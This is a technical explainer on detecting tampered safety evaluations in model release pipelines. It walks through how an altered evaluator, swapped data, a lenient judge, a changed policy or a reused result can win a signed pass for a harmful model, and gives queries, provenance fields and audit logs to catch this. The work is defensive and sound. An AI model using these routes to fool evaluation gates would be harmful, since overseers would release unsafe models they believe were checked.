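# Detecting Silent Compromise of Automated Evaluation Gates in Model Release Pipelines

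## How an evaluation gate releases a model and what its signature certifies

Organisations that run AI models in products replace them often. Engineers retrain a model on new data, adjust it for a new task or compress it to cut running costs, and each time someone has to decide whether the new version can replace the old one. Many organisations leave much of that decision to software. One program gives the new version test prompts and scores its answers, and another compares the scores with a written policy. A version that meets the policy moves on towards production. This process is part of machine learning operations, or MLOps. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on MLOps pipelines, describes a gated approval workflow that combines automated evaluation with manual review before production.

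A *candidate* is a version of a model that its developers propose for release. The *evaluator* is the code, test data, scoring rules and any judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) that produce the candidate's results. The *evaluation gate* is the automated step that reads the results and the policy and releases or holds the candidate. *Promotion* is the candidate's move to the next stage, such as from testing to production.

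The gate acts on the evaluator's report. To protect the report from tampering after it is written, the evaluator can sign it with a cryptographic key, and the gate can reject reports without a valid signature. But if an attacker has altered the evaluator itself, the evaluator signs a wrong result with the right key, and every later signature check succeeds.

### From the training run to production

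Suppose a company's policy allows a model to give harmful answers to at most 2% of a fixed set of 1,000 test prompts, or 20 prompts. The candidate for release, variant B, is a fine-tuned version of the company's chat model. Its true rate of harmful answers is 9%.

The training run leaves a folder containing the weights (the numbers set by training), a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The pipeline computes a *digest* of these files, a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes. It then uses this digest to identify variant B, because a label such as "latest" can point to different files on different days. The evaluator loads the files, sends the model the 1,000 prompts, scores the answers, writes a result that names the digest, and signs it. The gate compares the signed result with the policy. If the result meets the policy, the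 gate marks the version as approved in the model registry, a catalogue of versions and their status, and the deployment step copies the approved files to the servers that answer users.

TFX, a toolkit for production pipelines built on Google's TensorFlow library, follows nearly this sequence. According to TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, the Evaluator measures the new model on an evaluation dataset and compares the results with the developers' thresholds and with a baseline, such as the model now in service. If the model meets the criteria, the Evaluator "blesses" it. In the sample configuration, accuracy must reach 0.5 and must not fall below the baseline's by more than a rounding error. The Pusher, which releases the model, takes this blessing as an input. The sample code in TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* also gives it the model, a destination, and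 a second blessing from an optional check that the model can run, but not the answers the model gave in the evaluation.

Other products register a model before evaluating it. In Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs*, registering a new version starts a job that runs evaluation, approval and deployment in turn. The approval step can involve a person, who looks at the metrics on the version's page and clicks a button to tag the version as approved. The job resumes when it finds the tag. This human check may add little protection against a compromised evaluator, because the approver reads the metrics that the evaluation step logged. If that step logged a failure rate of 1.4% for variant B, the approver would see the same figure.

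### Digests, signatures and signed models

A hash function turns a file of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. According to *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012), digests are used to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was computed. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly construct a file that matches a given digest or find two files with the same digest.

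A digital signature ties a digest to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. To sign a message, a program computes its digest and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the message and the key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it later, a property called non-repudiation. None of this guarantees that the signed information is true.

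Model developers have had a common format for such signatures since June 2025, when Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented one in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A model consists of many files, and separate signatures would be hard to keep together, so the OMS format lists every file with its hash and puts a single signature over the whole list. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards organisation OASIS, recommends the format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes how a verifier validates the signature on the list, then recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the listed one. A single mismatch makes the signature invalid. NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC Catalog with an OMS signature since March 2025.

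A pipeline's last chance to check the files is just before the model starts. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an early proof of concept for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of servers. A small program runs before the model, verifies the signature and the signer's identity, and stops the model from starting if either is wrong. Variant B would pass because its files are exactly the ones that the company's training run produced, and the check does not cover how the model behaves.

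### Signed claims about a model

Signatures can cover more than files. An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact that names its digest, what is claimed and who claims it. CoSAI sorts the claims into three types, each of which ends with the words "as attested by identity A":

- An integrity claim is that model X has a certain digest.
- A provenance claim is that model X came out of process P with inputs I. A *provenance record* in the fuller sense lists the inputs, code, environment and identities that produced an artifact or a result.
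- A generic property claim is that model X has property P. One of CoSAI's examples is a score on a benchmark dataset.

An evaluation result is a generic property claim, which is much harder to check than an integrity claim. Anyone who holds the files can recompute a digest in minutes, but checking a score requires measuring the model again. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* makes a similar point with a phone maker's signed software update. A single signed description makes three claims: the update has a certain hash, its version number is unique, and it works correctly and has no known attack vectors. The phone maker's security team can check the hash and version number against a log, but the third claim needs a security company that analyses the update for malware.

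CoSAI is not entirely consistent on how far a signature supports a claim about a model's performance. In its paper, CoSAI says users of a signed model "can be assured" of its performance on a test dataset if the attestation contains the figure. That holds only for users who already trust the signer to measure correctly and report what it measured. Elsewhere in the paper, CoSAI puts the decision to trust the signer first and states that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

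Many evaluation results are unsigned. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none of them cryptographically signs its results, so their integrity depends on the developer's own reporting. (OpenAI had scheduled its service to close at the end of November 2026.) Ansari rates descriptive evaluation reports as deployable now, but cryptographically attestable ones as still in need of research. The current release of *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a common format for evaluating AI agents, also produces unsigned reports, which any party in the chain could edit. Its developers plan to add signatures. An attacker with write access to an unsigned report can change the results without tampering with the evaluator. The company in the example has blocked this easier attack.

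### The statement that the evaluator signs for variant B

An honest run on variant B would find about 90 failures. The compromised evaluator reports 14, a rate of 1.4%, and signs.

The statement can follow the format of in-toto, an open-source project that defines verifiable claims about how people produce software. Its *Statement layer specification* divides a statement into the subject, which is the artifact with its digest, and the predicate, which holds whatever the signer claims about the artifact. Software matches a statement to an artifact by digest alone and can ignore the artifact's name. For test results, in-toto has a predicate with fields for the overall result, the configuration and the tests that passed or failed. The table fills in these fields for variant B and adds the time of the run, which the gate needs to reject old results.

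| Field | Content for variant B | What a recipient needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The name "variant-b" and the SHA-256 digest of its file list | The model files |
| Predicate type | Test result | The published format |
| Configuration | Digests of the prompts, scoring rules, evaluator code, policy and intended use | Copies of these items, and evidence that the run really used them |
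| Passed tests | Identifiers of 986 prompts | A new run of the evaluation |
| Failed tests | Identifiers of 14 prompts | A new run of the evaluation |
| Result | Passed | The two lists of prompts and the policy |
| Time | End of the run | A clock that the evaluator does not control |
| Signature (attached to the statement) | Made with the evaluator's private key | The evaluator's public key |

Gates differ in how strictly they decide whether to release a model. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) describes two lax designs that resemble common practice. A "planner-trusting" gate releases the candidate when every scheduled check has passed. A "signature-only" gate requires a signed, passing record for each mandatory check, but doesn't check who signed the record or which version of the model it covers. The paper proposes a stricter gate that accepts a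 record only if it meets six conditions.

Variant B's statement meets all the gate's conditions. The signature verifies under a key that the policy authorises for this evaluation, because the evaluator signed exactly these bytes with its own key. The statement refers to the policy's current rules for the evaluation, which set what the evaluation depends on, how old a result may be and who may sign. It names the intended use for which the company wants to release the model. The digests it records, including variant B's own, match those of the candidate at the gate. The result is recent, and its status is a pass. A compromised evaluator can still meet the fourth condition, matching digests, even though the evaluator's code is one of the recorded items, because the evaluator writes the record and can copy in the digest of the approved code.

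The final decision is then simple logic. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) expresses a gate of this kind as a formula:

Accept = (g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) ∧ (q ≥ θ)

Each g is a hard check, such as a valid signature or a matching digest, and equals 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The score is q, the threshold is θ, and ∧ means "and", so a high score cannot make up for a failed check. If q is the share of harmless answers, the policy sets θ at 98%. The evaluator reports 98.6%, and the gate accepts variant B because no signature check tests whether that score is correct. An uncompromised evaluator would have reported about 91%, and the gate would have held the variant back even with every g still equal to 1.

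The gate may also sign its own decision. SLSA, a software supply chain security framework, defines a "verification summary" that records the verifier, the policy and the outcome, and can list the digests of the attestations the verifier relied on. Users who trust the verifier may then accept the artifact without checking those attestations. SLSA requires them to accept only particular pairs of signer and verifier, which stops one organisation from signing in another's name. In variant B the summary is accurate, because the gate did apply the policy and the figures it had did satisfy that policy. Later users therefore receive a second valid signature based on the same false count.

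### A forged signature, a stolen key and a false report

False statements can reach a gate with a signature attached in three ways, and signature checks stop only one of them.

The first is forgery, where someone without the key tries to produce a signature that verifies, or edits a statement after the evaluator has signed it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues formally that this is infeasible. An attestation is a pair (R, σ), where R is the record of a run and σ = Sign(Hash(R)). To pass off a different record R* as genuine, an attacker must either forge a signature on its hash or find an R* with the same hash as R. With the paper's schemes, RSA-PSS signatures and SHA-256 hashes, the probability of either is practically zero. The argument covers only substituted records and does not show that the signing service recorded the run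 correctly.

An intruder may also sign with the genuine key, either by stealing it or by taking control of the signing machine. The signature then verifies even though the key's owner never made the statement. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes a phone that trusts its manufacturer's signature on updates. If a thief steals the signing key and sends a malicious update to one targeted user, the manufacturer cannot detect this from the signature alone. Short-lived signing certificates limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, and the manufacturer can check append-only logs for signatures it did not make. These logs are designed so that outsiders can detect the removal or alteration of past entries. Compromised pipelines have produced valid signatures, as in the incident at TanStack, a family of open-source software libraries.

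Variant B is a case of the third kind, in which the authorised signer signs a false statement. The evaluator ran and signed the count it produced, but the count is wrong. The signature would be the same whether the evaluator's operator lied or an outsider altered the scoring code without the operator's knowledge. Replacing the key would solve the problem if the key had been stolen, but it does not help here because the altered evaluator would sign its next false count with the new key.

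Designers of verification systems tend to exclude this case from their guarantees. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assume that an authorised signer reports what it measured, and leave attacks on that assumption to other controls. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a system that derives release recommendations from evaluation evidence, rejects a record in which someone has changed the recommendation from "block" to "pass", but its specification states that a successful check does not establish that the evidence came from a real run. *MemStrata* (2026), a study of memory in language models, likewise says of its own published results that hashes and signatures do not prevent a malicious reporter from fabricating a run.

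CoSAI's remedy for a false statement is for users to reduce their trust in the signer. The signature helps because the evaluator's operator cannot easily deny that the statement came from its key, but someone must first discover that the statement is false. CoSAI's approach comes from Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for a program that runs append-only logs. In that model, a claimant makes a claim, a believer acts on it, and a verifier tests whether it is true and reports false claims to an arbiter. In the release pipeline, the evaluator is the claimant and the gate is the believer. The verifier would be someone who repeats the evaluation, and the arbiter would be whoever can remove the evaluator's key from the accepted list. The gate can wait for the verifier before promoting the model, or promote it first and leave the verifier to catch errors afterwards. A pipeline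 that promotes on the signed result and has no verifier trusts the evaluator without checking its claims.

### False passes and weak evaluations

A *false pass* is a passing result for a candidate that an honest run of the same evaluation would have failed. *Silent promotion* is promotion on a false pass while every signature and routine check succeeds. A false pass does not always lead to silent promotion, because the gate might hold variant B for another reason, or the false result might arrive with a bad signature and set off an alarm.

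A false pass is defined by what an honest run would have found, which near the threshold depends partly on chance. If the prompts are independent, a candidate with a true rate of 2.5% should fail but would give 20 or fewer harmful answers in about 18% of honest runs, so one such pass does not show whether the evaluator is compromised. Variant B's true rate of 9% is far above the threshold. The chance of an honest run finding 20 or fewer harmful answers is below one in a billion billion, so chance cannot explain a report of 14.

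An honest evaluation can also pass a dangerous model because the test is too weak. Suppose that another candidate, variant C, answers harmfully only when users write in a language that none of the 1,000 prompts uses. An honest evaluator might correctly count 14 failures and sign that number. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same limit for AI scoring of research proposals. If the scoring rubric contains flawed criteria, attestation proves only that the model applied the flawed rubric consistently. Variant C's result is not a false pass, because every honest run of this evaluation would return about the same number. Detecting the problem requires better prompts. A second, independent run of the existing 1,000 prompts would expose variant B but pass variant C again.

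## Where a false pass can enter and which record would contradict it

A false pass can enter a release pipeline at seven points: the evaluator's code, its test data, its judge model or threshold, the model it tests, the result file, the store of earlier results, and the gate's policy. At each point, an attacker or a careless engineer can change the outcome while every signature still verifies. The change may still leave two values that no longer match, such as the digest of the code that ran and the digest of the code that reviewers approved. A database query can find the mismatch if the pipeline recorded both values.

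Checking who signed a record does not replace this comparison. In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) studied a gate that uses a signed description of each tool to hide dangerous tools from AI agents. Checking the signer's identity did not stop false values in a description from a trusted signer.

### Changes to the evaluator, its data or its judge

In Variant B, the false pass enters when someone edits the evaluator's scoring function so that it counts most harmful answers as harmless. The model files, prompts and policy stay the same, so their digests match, and the evaluator signs with its usual key. Only the evaluator's digest should differ, because the code that ran is not the version reviewers last approved.

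An attacker can get the same effect without touching the company's own code. If the scoring function uses an outside library to parse answers, an altered library changes the count but leaves the digest of the evaluator's source code the same. The record therefore also needs a digest of the environment, such as the container image (a file that packages a program with its libraries). This digest can still miss changes that an earlier job left on the machine. In SLSA's example, a build replaces a standard tool on a shared machine, and a later, harmless build runs the altered tool. SLSA's remedy is to start every build from a clean machine image.

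An attacker can cause a false pass by changing the test data, even if the evaluator's code is the approved version and runs correctly. The attacker might swap in easier prompts or edit the expected answers so that a harmful reply counts as acceptable. Either change alters the digest of the data. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the dataset revision, sample identifiers and sample order. It also recommends hashing the templates that turn samples into prompts, because formatting alone can change a model's behaviour.

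A digest of the data file does not show how much of the file the evaluator used. Suppose the evaluator skips 76 of the 90 prompts that variant B answers harmfully. It then reports 14 failures in 924 prompts, or 1.5%, which meets the policy. The data digest is correct, and only the number of scored prompts is wrong. In *Assay* (2026), a system that keeps signed evidence about AI-assisted software, the gate fails if fewer tests ran than earlier evidence reported, unless a person has approved a new claim that covers the change.

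When a judge model grades the answers, a change to the judge or its instructions can change the result. An evaluator that calls the judge by name over a network may get a new version under the same name, and someone can edit the instructions that tell the judge what counts as harmful. Both changes can happen without altering the evaluator's code, so the record needs the judge's exact version and a digest of its instructions.

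A changed threshold is easier to catch. If someone raises the evaluator's limit from 2% to 10%, an accurate count of 90 failures becomes a pass, and the signed statement lists 90 failed prompts next to the word "passed". A gate that applies the policy to the count will hold the candidate, but a gate that reads only the verdict will release it.

If a threshold depends on the model now in service, the record also needs that model's digest and scores. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) suggested such a comparison for models that learn continuously, where an updated model replaces the current one only if its performance on held-out data has not changed much. This forces an attacker to introduce changes gradually, so a policy with only a relative threshold could let through a long series of small declines.

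### The wrong model, an edited result or an old one

The gate's digest check already catches a release whose files differ from the ones evaluated. A swap during the evaluation is harder to detect. The evaluator may send its prompts to a server labelled "variant-b" that is running the previous, safer model. The count is then correct for the model that answered, but the evaluator puts variant B's digest in the statement. To detect the swap, an investigator needs the digest of the files the server loaded.

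SLSA's rules for software builds leave a gap when applied to evaluations. SLSA lets a build process report the digest of its own output unverified, because an attacker gains nothing from a false digest if the record still shows that the build used the wrong source. An evaluation measures a model that already exists, so a false digest transfers one model's score to another. Something other than the evaluator therefore has to supply the digest. In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a design for checking the work of AI agents, the gate compares the artifact named in the evidence with an outcome that the gate obtained independently. *Loop Engineering* (2026) applies a similar rule after deployment, where a verifier reads the version from the running system rather than from the deployment request.

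A correct result can also be altered before it is signed. Suppose the evaluator counts 90 failures and writes the number to a file, and another process with write access changes it to 14 before the signing program reads it. The digests of the candidate, code, data and policy are accurate, so comparing them doesn't reveal the change. An investigator has to recount the failures from the individual scores. If the pipeline keeps each score and each answer, the attacker must change 76 scores to match the false total, and 76 answers so that rescoring produces the same total.

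Stale evidence is an earlier result that a pipeline reuses even though something that affects the result has since changed. The old signature still verifies, so gates also need the conditions that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla set on age and matching digests. A cache can defeat those conditions if the evaluator saves its results under the model's name. Suppose the company retrains variant B and keeps the name. The evaluator then finds the earlier result, puts it in a new statement with the new digest and today's date, and signs the statement.

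SLSA describes a similar flaw in build caches. If the cache looks up saved output by the source file alone, an attacker can run a build with malicious settings and later builds will reuse its output. SLSA's remedy is to derive the lookup key from every input that affects the output. For evaluations, the raw answers and the resources used can also reveal that a result was reused. Two different models will almost never give 1,000 identical answers, and a run that took its result from a cache uses almost no processor time.

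### Changed policies and exceptions

The gate can release variant B even if the evaluator works correctly. If someone edits the policy to allow 10% harmful answers, the gate reads a true count of 90 and approves the model. The policy digest in the gate's decision would then differ from the digest of the approved policy. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* calls this tampering with recorded expectations. In its example, an attacker edits a configuration file so that the verifier also accepts code from a malicious source. SLSA's mitigation is to require authorisation for such edits, such as review by two people.

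Mukhopadhyay and Nalla point out that a team can shorten the list of mandatory checks by declaring a lower risk level for its model, so an attacker may not need to edit the threshold. Their prototype therefore makes the risk classification a mandatory check with its own signed evidence.

Exceptions can also remove the evaluation altogether. GitHub, a code-hosting service, lets a project require a check to succeed before a change goes through, but *Agentic process evidence* notes that a skipped or neutral check also meets the requirement. Someone who can cause the evaluation to be skipped can therefore get a model released without an evaluation result.

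Such releases are visible only if the gate records the reason for each decision. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate for language models that allows, quarantines or blocks each artifact and writes a machine-readable record of every decision. An investigator can use these records to list every release that went through on an exception and check who granted the exception.

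### A provenance record for an evaluation run

SLSA's provenance format for builds covers the inputs, the build platform's identity, the start and end times, and by-products such as logs. An evaluation record also needs the model's answers and their scores. The table gives a minimal record for one run.

| Field | Content | What a mismatch can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Digest of the model files that the server loaded | A different model answered the prompts |
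| Evaluator | Digests of the code and scoring rules | Someone changed how the evaluator counts |
| Environment | Digest of the container image, with driver versions | An altered library |
| Data | Digest of the prompts and expected answers; number of prompts scored | Swapped or skipped prompts |
| Judge | Exact version and digest of its instructions | A more lenient judge |
| Policy | Digest of the policy that the gate applied | A looser threshold or a missing check |
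| Raw outputs | Every answer and score, with digests | An edited total |
| Identities | Accounts that started the run, signed the result and released the model | Someone acted without authority |
| Times | Start and end of the run; creation time of the candidate | A result older than the model |
| Resources | Processor time and number of requests to the model | A run that never took place |
| Attempts | All runs started, including failed ones | Repeated runs until one passed |
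| Approvals | Who wrote and who approved each digest, and when | A change without review |

A candidate near the threshold is more likely to pass if it gets several attempts. If developers could run the evaluation five times on a model with a true failure rate of 2.5% and submit the best result, its chance of passing would rise from about 18% to about 63%, assuming the runs are independent. K-Veritas, the signing tool presented in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, therefore registers every run its observer detects, including failed and interrupted ones. One of its published records, for the training of a small language model, lists a duration of 2 hours 23 minutes, a peak GPU load of 99%, and one run with no failures.

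Developers can already produce much of this record. *AcroMELD* (2026), a project that trains a model to recover fillable forms from PDF files, uses digests to connect its data, configuration, code and selected model file to the final report. According to *AcroMELD*, this design prevents the reported model from silently drifting from its registered data or code, but does not make an experiment correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* adds that a run record does not guarantee an identical replay, which may also require details such as random states and how the server grouped requests.

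### Four queries

The first query looks for releases without a completed evaluation:

```
for each release r:
    complete = runs where run.candidate = r.deployed_digest
                      and run.status = "finished"
                      and run.prompts_scored = approved_data.prompt_count
    if complete is empty: report r
```

This kind of check would have caught a failure that *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes in a production gate for software that detects conditions in sensor readings. On one run, nobody had initialised one of the databases, so neither of the two checks for false alarms ran, and only six of eight consistency checks did. The gate still reported a pass, after 48 seconds. One of its rules counted violations only among checks that had produced a result, so with no results the count was zero. The gate stayed in this state, passing builds, for about two weeks.

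Jeon's repair compared the number of checks that ran with the number in the test definitions, and added a third outcome, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next build failed. Before the repair, the only outward sign of trouble was the short runtime, which looked like good performance.

The second query looks for components that changed without review:

```
for each run behind a release:
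    for each part in (evaluator, environment, data, judge, policy):
        if no approval exists where approval.digest = run.digest[part]
                                and approval.time < run.start
                                and approval.reviewer ≠ approval.author:
            report run, part
```

The third scores the stored answers again:

```
for each run behind a release:
    recount = number of run.raw_outputs that the approved rules mark as harmful
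    if recount ≠ run.signed_failures: report run
```

If a judge model does the scoring, its grades may vary from run to run, and the query should allow for small differences. The fourth query looks for the wrong model and for reused results:

```
for each run behind a release:
    if run.loaded_model ≠ run.candidate
       or run.start < run.candidate_created
       or run.model_requests < run.prompts_scored
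       or run.raw_output_digest also appears in a run on another candidate:
            report run
```

Together, the queries cover all seven entry points. The first detects skipped prompts and evaluations that never ran. The second detects changes to the evaluator, data, judge and policy. The third detects an edited total and, if it applies the approved limit to the recount, a changed threshold. The fourth detects use of the wrong model or an old result.

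### What the queries find for variant B

The outcome for variant B depends on who wrote the record. In the example, the evaluator writes every field. An outside observer would be a separate system that computes the digest of the evaluator's code before starting it, runs the model on its own server, and keeps a copy of each answer.

| Query | Evaluator writes the record | Outside observer writes the record |
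|---|---|---|
| Completed evaluation | No finding | No finding, because all 1,000 prompts ran |
| Changed without review | No finding, because the evaluator copied in the approved digest | Reports the evaluator's code |
| Second scoring | No finding, if the evaluator also replaced 76 harmful answers | Reports about 90 failures against 14 |
| Wrong model or old result | No finding | No finding, because variant B did answer the prompts |

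If an attacker changed only the total and left the true answers in the record, the third query would expose the false pass even without an observer. But a careful attacker would leave nothing for any of the four queries to find. The argument that a false pass leaves a mismatch therefore holds only if the compromised component cannot write both values the query compares.

### Fields that the evaluator cannot write

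SLSA requires this condition at its stricter levels. A build platform runs its customers' build steps in one area and writes the provenance in another, called the control plane. At Level 3, the highest build level, the control plane must generate or verify every provenance field except the output digest, and the build steps must not be able to access the signing key. By this standard, variant B's evaluator has too much control, because it holds its own key and writes its own digests. Under SLSA, the platform would sign a statement identifying the digest of the code it started and the inputs it supplied. The evaluator would still produce the failure count, which a gate could treat as unverified until someone recounts the failures.

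Research on operating systems supports the same separation. *Retrofitting Applications with Provenance-Based Security Monitoring* (2016) concerns web applications that record their own activity. An application can no longer do this reliably once an attacker controls the web server, so the researchers moved part of the recording into the operating system. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) warns that if a recorder trusts the programs already on a machine and one of them is compromised, the recorder produces deceptive records from the start.

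According to *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), if a recorder is to withstand an active attacker, every relevant event must pass through it, the attacker must be unable to tamper with it, and others must be able to verify it. Most existing recorders of this kind sit in the kernel, the core of the operating system, according to *No Provenance Left Behind* (2025). For variant B, a kernel recorder could show that the evaluator opened a scoring file with an unapproved digest, but not whether 14 was the right count.

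A digest taken only when the evaluator starts can miss later changes. An evaluator with the approved digest could then download a new scoring file. SLSA Level 3 allows builds to call outside services and requires only a best effort to list everything they fetch. A company could prevent such downloads by cutting the evaluator off from the network and supplying every file in advance.

In K-Veritas, an observer on the researcher's machine monitors the program and sends one digest of the whole session to a remote service. The service holds the key and signs, so the researcher cannot sign a false record directly. But because the service receives only the digest, the record is only as reliable as the observer and the machine it runs on.

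### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

An outside observer is also software, and an attacker may compromise it or something beneath it. The best-known account of this problem is a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to hide an attack in a compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary that the machine can run. The C compiler is itself written in the language C, so each version compiles the next. The attack has three steps:

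1. Add code that recognises the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts the attacker's password.
2. Add code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new binary.
3. Compile this source once, install the resulting binary, and delete both additions from the source.

The compiler's source is now clean, but the installed binary inserts the attack into every compiler it builds from that source, so reading source code cannot reveal the attack.

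The same could happen to an evaluator. Reviewers could read every line of its code and approve the digest, while a compromised compiler made the program report 14 where it should report 90. The second query would find no mismatch because the source digests would be equal. Adding the compiler's digest to the record raises the same doubt about whatever built the compiler. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* acknowledges this problem for its own tool. A compromised operating system, or malicious firmware beneath it, can give the observer false readings, and anyone who steals the signing key can attest to anything. Thompson expected such flaws to be harder to detect at each lower level.

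Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed Thompson's own test of the attack. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson subverted another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes, reports from online posts that someone saw the compiler's binary grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The notes are weak evidence, but if they are right, the binary's size revealed an attack that could not be found by reading the source.

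Wheeler's method uses a second compiler, T, to check a suspect compiler with binary A and source code s. The notation c(s, X) means the binary that compiler X produces from s.

1. Compile s with A and check that c(s, A) = A. This control shows that the compiler can reproduce itself.
2. Compile s with T to get B₁ = c(s, T). B₁ will usually have different bytes from A, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as s prescribes.
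3. Compile s with B₁ to get B₂ = c(s, B₁).
4. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

If A is a faithful translation of s, then A and B₁ produce identical output from identical input, so B₂ equals A. If A contains hidden code, B₂ lacks it and the two files differ. Steps 2 and 3 don't use A, so A cannot influence B₂. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, with gcc as T.

The method works even if T contains malicious code, as long as nothing in T would affect this test in the same way as the attack in A. An attacker would have to subvert both compilers, which is less likely if they have different authors, ages and hardware. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source. If someone wrote the attack openly in the source, the files would still match, and a reviewer would have to find it by reading the source.

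Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in one version of the source but not the next. An attacker could likewise alter the evaluator for variant B's run and restore it an hour later. The second query therefore checks every run behind a release instead of just comparing the evaluator's current code with an old copy.

Only part of Wheeler's test applies to evaluations. The bit-for-bit comparison needs a deterministic program, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Scoring with fixed rules is deterministic, so a second team can write its own scoring program, run it on the stored answers and compare all 1,000 scores. The two programs may still produce the same wrong count if both use the same altered library. If the team also generates the answers again, it needs a repeat run and a statistical comparison.

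### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no single person or account controls enough steps to cause a false pass. Papernot traces the idea to the principles for secure computer systems by Saltzer and Schroeder, who preferred a protection that needs two keys to one that needs only one. In the company's pipeline, the engineers who edit the evaluator should not approve its digest. The account that runs the evaluator should not be able to write the observer's fields, and the team that wants to release variant B should not be able to edit the policy.

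Software can enforce some of these rules. In *Assay*, the program that keeps the evidence stops anyone from reviewing their own claim. *Assay* also warns that a worker who can read the signing key can forge the whole record. It uses the same secret key to create and check signatures, so any program that can check the record could also forge it. Public-key signatures, such as the one on variant B's result, avoid this problem.

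*Loop Engineering* calls a check "source-independent" if its evidence comes from a different system than the one that acted, even if the same person or organisation controls both. Such a check would catch variant B's evaluator if the attacker controlled only the evaluator, but it might not stop an administrator who controls both systems. SLSA's Level 3 does not cover a malicious insider at the build platform either, and leaves users to decide which platforms they trust.

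Reviews can also fail even when both reviewers' accounts work as intended. SLSA lists three cases that it does not address: two trusted people collude, a harmful change looks harmless, or a reviewer approves without reading. Suppose the edit to variant B's scoring function is submitted as a fix for false alarms, and a second engineer approves it in good faith. The outside observer would then record an approved digest, so the second query would return nothing. The third would also return nothing, because it would apply the newly approved rules and count 14 failures again. To expose the error, someone would have to score the answers with a separately written program or read enough of them to notice the harmful ones.

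## What append-only audit logs can and cannot prove

An outside observer's record of variant B's run would expose the false count only if nobody changes the record afterwards. An intruder with write access to the database could replace the altered evaluator's digest with the approved one, or delete the record of the run. An append-only log makes such changes detectable because its operator regularly hands out a short value computed from every entry so far.

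### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

The simplest design is a hash chain. The log stores each entry with a digest computed from that entry and the previous digest:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ)

H is the hash function, dᵢ is the entry, and ‖ joins two values end to end. If someone edits an entry, its digest and every later digest change. An auditor who saved yesterday's last digest can recompute the chain and see that the digest no longer matches. Without an old digest, the auditor would miss the edit, because whoever made it can recompute the whole chain too.

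A chain is slow to check. To show that an early entry belongs to a chain of one million, the operator has to supply nearly a million values. A Merkle tree needs far fewer. The log hashes its entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the two kinds of hash in the public logs for website certificates:

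leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a node as an entry. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, producing a signed tree head, also called a checkpoint.

### A tree of eight evaluation results

SHA-256 takes too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that multiplies the left value by 3 and the right value by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. The log holds eight evaluation results, and each leaf is the number of failures in one result. Variant B's 14 failures are the sixth entry.

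```
                    59
            /                \
          48                  45
        /    \              /    \
      99      93          31      36
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    12   9  17   6      11  14  8   16
```

The pair 11 and 14, for example, gives 33 + 98 = 131, which becomes 31. Suppose that after the false pass is discovered, someone changes the 14 to 90 to hide the evaluator's error. The three values above it become 63, 41 and a root of 31, but the operator has already signed a root of 59.

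An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree without revealing the other entries in full. The gate has variant B's entry and the signed root. The operator sends the three missing values, 11, 36 and 48, and the gate works upwards:

1. 11 and 14 give 31.
2. 31 and 36 give 45.
3. 48 and 45 give 59, the signed root.

A *consistency proof* shows that a larger tree still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose an auditor saved the root, 61, when the log had six entries. Two entries later, the operator signs a new root, 59, and sends the auditor 48, 31 and 36. The auditor combines 48 and 31 to get the old root, then combines all three values to get the new one. Because 48 and 31 went into both roots, the first six entries are unchanged. With the toy hash, an operator could easily cheat by finding other numbers that give the same results, but this is infeasible with SHA-256.

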